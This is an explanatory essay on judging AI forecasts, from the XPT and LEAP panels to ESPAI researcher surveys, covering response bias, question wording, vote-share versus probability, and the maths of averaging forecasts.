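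Another reason for caution about the experts' lead on AI is that it could come partly from a general tendency to expect a lot from technology. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

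The organisers also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That gap is about ten times the one between experts and superforecasters, and would put a typical member of the public around the 3rd percentile of participants. This is the XPT's strongest evidence in favour of experts, but it concerns ordinary people who agreed to answer questions, and commentators who follow AI every day may do better.

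Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits both methods. But predicting no change would have failed on the AI benchmarks. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and perhaps beat predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

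### Why these scores don't settle the risk of extinction

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI's long-term danger. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about the benchmarks, but that is not enough reason to side with them on long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on those risks were all close to zero, so the most accurate participants did not lean towards either high or low risk. Superforecasters' errors on the benchmarks are a good reason to think they underestimated how fast AI would improve, which matters for the risk. But a forecast of extinction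 also depends on whether people would lose control of very capable systems and whether that would kill everyone, and benchmark results have not tested anyone's judgement on either question.

Waiting until 2100 won't help much either. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case the Brier scores on this question will be 0.0009 for the experts' median and 0.00001 for the superforecasters'. Both are nearly perfect, so we would learn almost nothing from comparing them.

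Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. Slow replies may partly explain this. One participant recalled that replies often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details of their own reasoning.

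More XPT questions will have outcomes in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, that would be a much more serious failure for the superforecasters than any of the benchmark results.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP improves on the XPT by including far more AI experts and by surveying the same panel about once a month, which shows who changes their mind. Most of the forecasts are about 2030 or later, but a few of the short-term ones can already be compared with events. The table combines figures from the Forecasting Research Institute and from Todd, who is on the panel.

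| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was higher than most) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
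| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Every forecast in the table was too low or looks likely to be, and the largest errors were on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the programming score to reach 33% at the end of 2030. AI reached that score about five years earlier.

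That jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five. The previous top four models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The site also changes its problems over time, which may be why Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

The task-length question uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and not far below the experts'.

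This survey, the panel's eighth, also reversed the usual order, with superforecasters expecting faster progress than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the AI experts did. The surveys defined advanced AI differently, so the dates do not show exactly how far each group moved, but it is out of date to treat superforecasters as the sceptics about AI's capabilities.

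The change seems recent. As late as December 2025, experts on LEAP usually expected more progress than superforecasters did when the two groups disagreed. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as experts did. The public's average forecast hardly changed. Superforecasters may have started too low and then learned faster, but nobody can score the 2040 forecasts yet.

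### Todd's comparison of all the groups

Todd's ranking is the only one here that covers all four groups. It puts company leaders first and AI experts ahead of superforecasters and the public. The ranking is useful, but it is one person's judgement based on a handful of questions. It also doesn't fit every question, since superforecasters were slightly closer than experts on task length.

A more serious limit is that most of the outcomes followed one trend. AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so whichever group expected the most progress was bound to look best. If progress had stalled in 2025, company leaders would have ranked last with the same forecasts. A ranking like this shows who was right about the recent trend, but not who would notice first if it ended.

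Todd also had a stake in the scoring. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused it of repeating company leaders' hype. A finding that faster forecasts did better is therefore partly a defence of that article. But Todd is open about the misses. Of five formal LEAP forecasts, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow. Todd also gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open maths problem by the end of 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off".

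Todd's account of the errors may be more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate. Todd often chose a number halfway between, which was too low when the faster trend continued. The other mistake was treating benchmark scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so adding the same two points to 10% gives a forecast of 12%, which is far too low.

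Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. So almost everyone underestimated what AI systems can do and how much money they earn, but so far not their effect on the economy as a whole.

### How good company leaders' forecasts have been

80,000 Hours agrees with Todd that company leaders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. But the leaders didn't answer the XPT or LEAP questions as a group, and neither Todd nor 80,000 Hours gives them a Brier score. Todd's rule that their "six months" meant six to 18 months is also generous, because it counts a forecast as correct if the event happens at any time in a 12-month window.

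The rule is even less helpful for long-range forecasts. In early 2025 the leaders said AGI would arrive in two to five years. Multiplying that by the same factor of up to three gives two to 15 years, or roughly 2027 to 2040. Most of the other forecasters' dates fall in or near that range, so the rule hardly helps anyone choose between them. No one has shown that a correction that worked for forecasts of a few months also works for forecasts of several years.

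### The nearest evidence about online commentators

No study has scored a representative sample of online commentators. This would be hard even if all commentators made checkable predictions, because there is no list of them to sample from. Sarma and colleagues find that even among professional forecasts of AGI, too few have known outcomes to check anyone's calibration. The best available evidence comes from people who resemble commentators in some way, and it is mixed.

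Some self-selected online forecasters have done well. The Metaculus crowd came first in Steinhardt's comparison. Respondents to a survey about 2025 by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, also did well. The AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mostly through the social network X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. They were unusually convinced that AI would advance quickly, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

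| Question about the end of 2025 | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
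| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. They were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, with no strong lean in either direction. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the result, and the average across the five was 81%. That is excellent calibration, but fewer than four in ten respondents gave a usable range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

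FrontierMath allows a rough comparison with LEAP. The AI Digest's median respondent expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. On this question, people who had found a survey through social media beat a panel chosen for expertise, though luck played some part in how close they came. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%, while the survey was open. The median of the earlier answers was well below the final result and that of the later ones was somewhat above it, so the errors partly cancelled out.

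The respondents were worse at predicting events outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold. They overestimated how many Americans would see technology as the country's biggest problem. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the score for saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

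Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. A commentator's accuracy about next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for their AGI date, just as short-run accuracy in the XPT was weak evidence about extinction.

Another online audience looked much less well calibrated. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of a personal website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give a range for each that they thought was 90% likely to contain the answer. Carlini (2025) found the ranges far too narrow, even before the outcomes were known. One question was about the share of participants in a programming contest that the best AI system would beat. No possible answer fell inside more than half of the readers' ranges, but about 90% of them would have contained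 the true answer if the readers had been well calibrated. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people who thought AGI was imminent and in those who thought language models were a fad.

The results from these two audiences suggest that online opinion varies in accuracy. The difference may come from who chose to answer, or from how each survey asked for the ranges. Both groups are also mostly readers, and the people who write popular posts and newsletters could be better informed than their readers, or more attached to their own predictions.

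The scenario *AI 2027* is closer to actual commentary. Published online in April 2025, it tells a story of AI's path to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and includes many specific numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, covering about eight months of the story in 12 months. In July 2026 they raised this preliminary estimate to about 75%. They judged that most predictions without numbers were on pace.

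*AI 2027* has a good record so far for such a dramatic scenario. It predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach $18 billion a year, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. It also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. The authors graded themselves, and some of the grades depend on choices they made. On task length, for example, progress ran at 104% of the pace predicted by their original model but only 66% of the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error. The part of the scenario that drew the most attention, the rise to superintelligence in 2027, cannot be scored yet.

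Lifland's record shows that one result is weak evidence about a forecaster. In 2021 Lifland predicted far too low a MATH score in Steinhardt's first contest, missing by even more than the Hypermind crowd. Four years later Lifland helped write a scenario in which progress was somewhat faster than it turned out to be. Adjusting Lifland's forecasts upwards after the first miss would have made the second forecast less accurate.

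## Checking who answered a survey and what they were asked

Nobody can yet check most survey answers about AI, so readers have to judge them by how the organisers ran the survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Researchers may have become more worried since then, but the two surveys may also have reached different kinds of researcher. The surveys asked about different things too, since a person can hope for slower progress without wanting anyone to enforce it.

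The 2023 ESPAI is a good survey to practise on, because its organisers published the questions, a typical invitation letter and the anonymised answers.

### The invitation list

The "experts" in a headline may be experts in something other than AI. The respondents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* are foreign policy experts. They should know a lot about how governments might respond to AI, but there is less reason to defer to them on what AI will be able to do in 2035.

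A survey's results can depend heavily on who answers it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A survey of "people who work in AI" could therefore give very different results depending on how many respondents worked at a company like Anthropic.

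According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, ESPAI's organisers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. Anyone can check a selection rule like this, whereas a hand-picked list of experts may reflect the organisers' own views.

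Under this rule, someone who works on unreleased models at a company and published nothing at those venues in 2022 would still not have been invited. The rule also lets in people who are fairly new to the subject. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

A change in the invitation list can also look like a change of opinion. The 2022 edition covered only two of the six venues surveyed in 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is ESPAI's term for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the date by which respondents gave it a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 in the 2023 one. Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues explained the shift and found that, in 2023, respondents from the two original venues and the four new ones gave HLMI dates only about three months apart, so the added venues cannot explain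 a 13-year change.

### The people who replied

ESPAI received 2,778 replies in 2023, a response rate of 15%. A low rate matters if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't, which is called non-response bias. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. The analysis suggested a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and 15% is respectable by that standard.

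A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Katja Grace, who wrote the *FAQ*, adds that the survey's organisers did not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. Grace leads ESPAI, a competing survey, so she is not a neutral judge. O'Donovan's survey had 53% more respondents than ESPAI, so a reader who looked only at the number of respondents would have preferred it.

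A higher response rate is less protection than it seems, though. Suppose that a share $r$ of the people invited reply, and that a share $s$ of those give at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction. If $n$ is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone invited is

$$rs + (1-r)n$$

In ESPAI, $r$ was 15% and $s$ was 58%, so the median for everyone invited is at least 5% only if $n$ is at least 49%. If only 4% had replied, with the same answers, $n$ would have needed to be only slightly higher, just under 50%. In either case, the median would fall below 5%, though perhaps not far below, if non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to give a chance of at least 5%. Knowing why people didn't reply is therefore more useful than knowing exactly how many did.

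ESPAI's organisers tried to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They also offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, which gave people with no particular interest in the subject a reason to answer. They first tested this by offering the payment to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so they then offered it to everyone.

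The organisers then looked up public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. The table shows which groups were under-represented and how their answers compared with other respondents'.

| Group | Presence among respondents | Their answers |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common as among non-respondents | Same median chance of extremely bad outcomes as academics (5%) |
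| Women | 66% as common as among non-respondents | Less extreme expectations, good or bad |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to reply as the average | Citation count made no significant difference to HLMI dates |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to reply as the average | Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier |

None of these differences looks large enough to change the main results much. Only about one in ten people on the list were women, and more replies from Asia would probably have made the HLMI date slightly earlier. But the comparison covers only characteristics the organisers could look up, so it can't show what the non-respondents thought about AI.

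### The charge of selection bias

Critics of ESPAI suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more willing to take part, which would inflate its estimates of risk. The suspicion is reasonable because AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, has links to the community that works on AI's dangers, and some people in that community were enthusiastic about the survey. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such surveys may instead over-represent optimists about the field.

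Grace's best reply to the critics draws on a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Some answered "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (the subject had come up in conversation a few times). These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI. Yet their median estimate, like that of all respondents, was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

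Grace also points out that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, which means few of them can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

This is a strong reply to the charge that worried researchers produced the 5%, but it does not rule out every kind of selection. A researcher who considers long-range forecasts worthless might decline whether or not they had thought much about AI's social impact, and might also have given a lower number. In 2024 the organisers asked people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only 12 did, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, for example more attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Twelve people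 are too few to show how common this is. The test also concerns only risk, so it cannot show whether enthusiasts for fast progress were more likely to reply.

The reply defends the sample by pointing to people who had barely considered the subject, which also gives a reason to trust their estimates less. An estimate from someone who can't remember thinking about a question is close to a first guess. The 5% may represent what AI researchers would say if asked, but that doesn't make it a careful forecast.

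Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a somewhat higher median probability of extinction or a similar loss of power, 9%. They may have learned something by thinking about it, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried. An appendix to the paper reports a much wider gap on extremely bad outcomes. Of those who had thought a lot about the subject, 71% gave such outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But only 38% of all respondents gave them a chance of 10% or more. For all three percentages to be right, only about 3% of those who had thought a moderate amount could have done so. One of the figures is therefore probably wrong, which is a reason to be wary of quoting them.

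### Asking for a year or for a probability

The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. ESPAI asked about dates in two ways and assigned respondents to one or the other at random:

- **Fixed probabilities:** in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
- **Fixed years:** what is the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?

A person with settled views should give matching answers whether asked for years or for probabilities. But respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The usual headline date of 2047 comes from combining the two sets of answers into one curve, and few readers will know how much they differ.

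The effect also appears in the individual answers, before they are combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 20 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%.

The organisers assigned the formats at random, so the gap can't be due to different kinds of people answering each one. The gap suggests that many researchers had no definite date in mind and worked one out from the information in the question.

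A change between two editions of a survey is easier to trust than a single date, provided that the wording stayed the same. In 2022 the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. A year later, even the question format that produced later dates put it 34 years away. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, although we can't be sure what date they expected.

### Every task and every occupation

ESPAI asked some respondents about HLMI, which is defined in terms of tasks, and others about the "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. A job is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. But the date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI.

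Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The format doesn't explain it either, because the gap appears in both formats. The table gives the median answers Adamczewski reports.

| Event | Years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90% | Chance within the stated years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
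| Machines can do every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they note some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That might explain part of the gap, but surely not all seven decades of it. The full automation question also came after several others. Respondents first had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most popular category was computing and mathematics. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate, perhaps their own, may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

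A third estimate in the survey is closer to the HLMI date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and 93 from the question about full automation. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because the median area could reach human level long before the slowest one does.

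People who cite the survey usually mention only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited it and found seven that gave a result for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Adamczewski prefers to treat HLMI and full automation as the same question in two wordings, and gets a single date of 2073 after also changing how the answers are combined. Anyone who quotes 2047 should also mention 2116, whether or not 2073 is the best single date.

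### Small probabilities

Questions about unlikely disasters can be even more sensitive to wording. In 2023 Karger and colleagues reported an experiment in which members of the public with college degrees estimated the risk of human extinction. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first estimate is 750,000 times the second. The second version both changed the answer format and added examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

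ESPAI's respondents also gave a median of 5%, which raises the question of whether they too would have given a tiny number in the other format. AI Impacts sets out Grace's reasons for doubting it:

- A researcher who really believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
- Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them meant something minuscule.
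- Researchers who have thought a lot about AI's impact have probably come across other low-probability events, yet they give similar or slightly higher numbers.
- The effect is extreme and, as far as Grace knows, researchers have observed it only once.

The first of these is weaker than it looks, because it would have applied equally well to the members of the public in the experiment, whose median was also 5% until the format changed. The evidence from people who have thought more about the subject is better, although they may have thought about it because they were already worried. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public, so their answers would probably shift less, but giving half of them the "1 in X" version would test this.

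Even if the effect carries over, it isn't clear whether to believe 5% or 1 in 15 million. Comparing extinction with lightning may help people think about small numbers, or it may simply push them towards giving one. The experiment concerns probabilities close to zero, so it is no reason to distrust survey answers in general, such as estimates of the chance of HLMI by 2047.

ESPAI's extinction questions produced a smaller inconsistency. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. A different random group gave a median chance of 10% that the same outcome would happen because people could not control AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so a reader should not put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10% in this survey.

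It is also easy to shorten "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to "extinction". Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction itself, and thinks it may be a small part. The question therefore doesn't give the probability that everyone dies.

### Predicted votes and probabilities

Sometimes the survey is sound but the published summary misreports the answers. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would do things such as write prize-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. Respondents predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this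 forecast as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Likewise, an expert could be certain that most panellists would choose moderate progress and still expect 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress.

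Let $p$ be the probability that an expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose the expert thinks that a share $a$ of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that a share $b$ would choose it even if it didn't. The share the expert should expect is

$$pa + (1-p)b$$

This equals $p$ for every expert only if $a$ is 100% and $b$ is zero, meaning the whole panel agrees on what happened. If $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 17%, an expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should predict a share of about 23%. Panellists are unlikely to agree completely. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, said that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened by 2025, while others found that hard to believe.

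Murphy defended the question by saying that it let the organisers reward accurate answers. They can count votes even if reasonable people never agree on whether progress was "rapid". This is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't justify calling the answers probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The original version had already spread, and that month Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still told readers that experts gave the rapid scenario "only a 23% chance".

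Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have led respondents to expect more. Murphy replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match. Bouchard's description of the slow scenario as nearly AGI looks overstated now, but a question with no option for stagnation can't show how many experts expected it.

Another survey shows how much experts can misjudge what their colleagues believe. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people to estimate the chance that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. Participants then guessed the median estimate of their own expert group.

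| Group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers and other academics | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% |

If the survey had asked only for guesses about colleagues and reported them as probabilities, AI experts and forecasters would have seemed to agree on a chance of just over 30%. The AI experts' own median estimate was more than three times the forecasters'. Only 18 AI experts and seven forecasters took part. Caviola and Saad also recruited partly through their professional contacts and through groups that study digital minds, so they probably reached too many people who take the idea seriously. The AI experts may have been right about their field and wrong only about the colleagues who took this survey. Even so, reporting their guesses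 as probabilities would have misrepresented what the participants themselves believed.

ESPAI's respondents may misjudge their colleagues too. Asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much". Yet the middle 70% of their estimates of the chance of HLMI within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%.

### A checklist for survey results

- **Invitations:** Who was on the list, and did the organisers use a rule that someone else could apply?
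- **Replies:** How many people answered, and did the invitation give away the topic?
- **Non-respondents:** Did the organisers compare them with respondents, and on opinions or only on things like age and job?
- **Event:** What exactly did the question describe, and does the headline describe the same thing?
- **Format:** Did respondents supply a year, a percentage or odds, and did another format give a different answer?
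- **Context:** What examples or earlier questions did respondents see first?
- **Meaning:** Is a reported "chance" the respondents' own probability, or their guess about what other people will say?
- **Changes:** If opinion seems to have moved, did both surveys use the same wording and invite the same kinds of people?

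## Combining many expert answers into one forecast

Even a well-run survey can produce answers so far apart that few can be close to the truth. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace accepts that individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate on average, but adds that we can't tell from this whether their combined judgement is good. An average can be close to the right answer even when almost every individual guess is far off, provided that some guesses are too high and others too low.

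### Why averaging helps

Suppose three forecasters predict next year's top score on a benchmark. They say 30%, 45% and 75%, so their mean is 50%. The table shows how they do if the score turns out to be 54% or 90%.

| | Result is 54% | Result is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of the three forecasters | 576, 81, 441 | 3,600, 2,025, 225 |
| Average squared error | 366 | 1,950 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 350 | 350 |
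| **Squared error of the mean** | **16** | **1,600** |

In both columns, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error minus the variance. This is true of any set of forecasts. If $x_i$ are the $n$ forecasts, $c$ is their mean and $\theta$ is the result, then

$$(c-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-c)^2$$

This follows from splitting each person's error into the distance from their forecast to the mean forecast and the distance from the mean forecast to the result. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the average square of each part plus a cross term, which is zero because distances from a mean sum to zero. The political scientist Scott Page summarizes the result as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity".

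When the result is 54%, the mean misses by 4 points, while the individual forecasts miss by 24, 9 and 21. When the result is 90%, all three forecasts are too low, and the mean misses by 40 points while the highest forecast misses by 15. The identity guarantees that the mean will do at least as well as the forecasters do on average, but not that it will be accurate.

The Brier score is a squared error, so the same guarantee covers probabilities. If one person says 100% and another says 0%, their average Brier score is 0.5 whatever happens, but the mean of 50% scores 0.25. *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) uses this to argue for combining probabilities by taking their plain mean. The gain can appear with very few people. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* describes an online contest where thousands of people gave probabilities for American football games. A randomly chosen player in 2004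 had a badly negative score on average, and so did the averaged forecasts of two players, but averaging the forecasts of three or more gave a positive score.

More disagreement can make a group's average forecast worse, because a bad opinion adds error as well as diversity. If a fourth forecaster joins our three and says 0%, the variance rises from 350 to 731, but when the result is 54% the mean misses by 16.5 points instead of 4. *Parallel axes and wise crowds* suggests that the identity explains why a devil's advocate is useful, since another opinion adds diversity. But as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains, the more diverse of two groups has the more accurate mean only if their members are equally accurate on average.

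The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection in 2007, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] The Error of Crowds*. He argued that averaging looks good because squared error gives so much weight to large misses, and that arguing with someone is not like taking an average. The objection is fair, since a planner who benefits only from being almost exactly right might do better to pick one forecast than to take a mean that matches nobody's view, and a person who hears a decisive argument should move more than halfway towards it. But readers of a survey can't argue with the respondents, so they have to combine the answers in some other way.

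### Errors that respondents share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one respondent's error and $r$ the correlation between the errors of any two respondents. The mean of $n$ forecasts then has an error variance of

$$s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first stays where it is. Dividing $s^2$ by the whole expression gives the number of independent respondents that the survey is worth:

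| Correlation between errors | 10 respondents | 100 respondents | 2,778 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. The typical error of their mean would be 55% of a single respondent's, compared with 61% for the mean of ten respondents. Twenty equally accurate people whose errors had a correlation of only 0.1 would be equivalent to about seven independent respondents, so their mean would typically be more accurate than that of all 2,778. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, because measuring the correlation would take many questions with known outcomes. But even a modest correlation makes the number of respondents a poor guide to accuracy.

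Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found similar diminishing returns when they ran an AI forecasting system repeatedly on the same questions. Averaging five runs instead of one lowered the Brier score sharply, but averaging 15 instead of five lowered it only modestly. Copies of one system presumably make many of the same mistakes.

AI researchers could share errors because they read many of the same papers and follow the same recent trends. A misleading result can mislead most of them. ESPAI's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Responding to that news was reasonable, but if the respondents overreacted or underreacted, many of them probably erred in the same direction.

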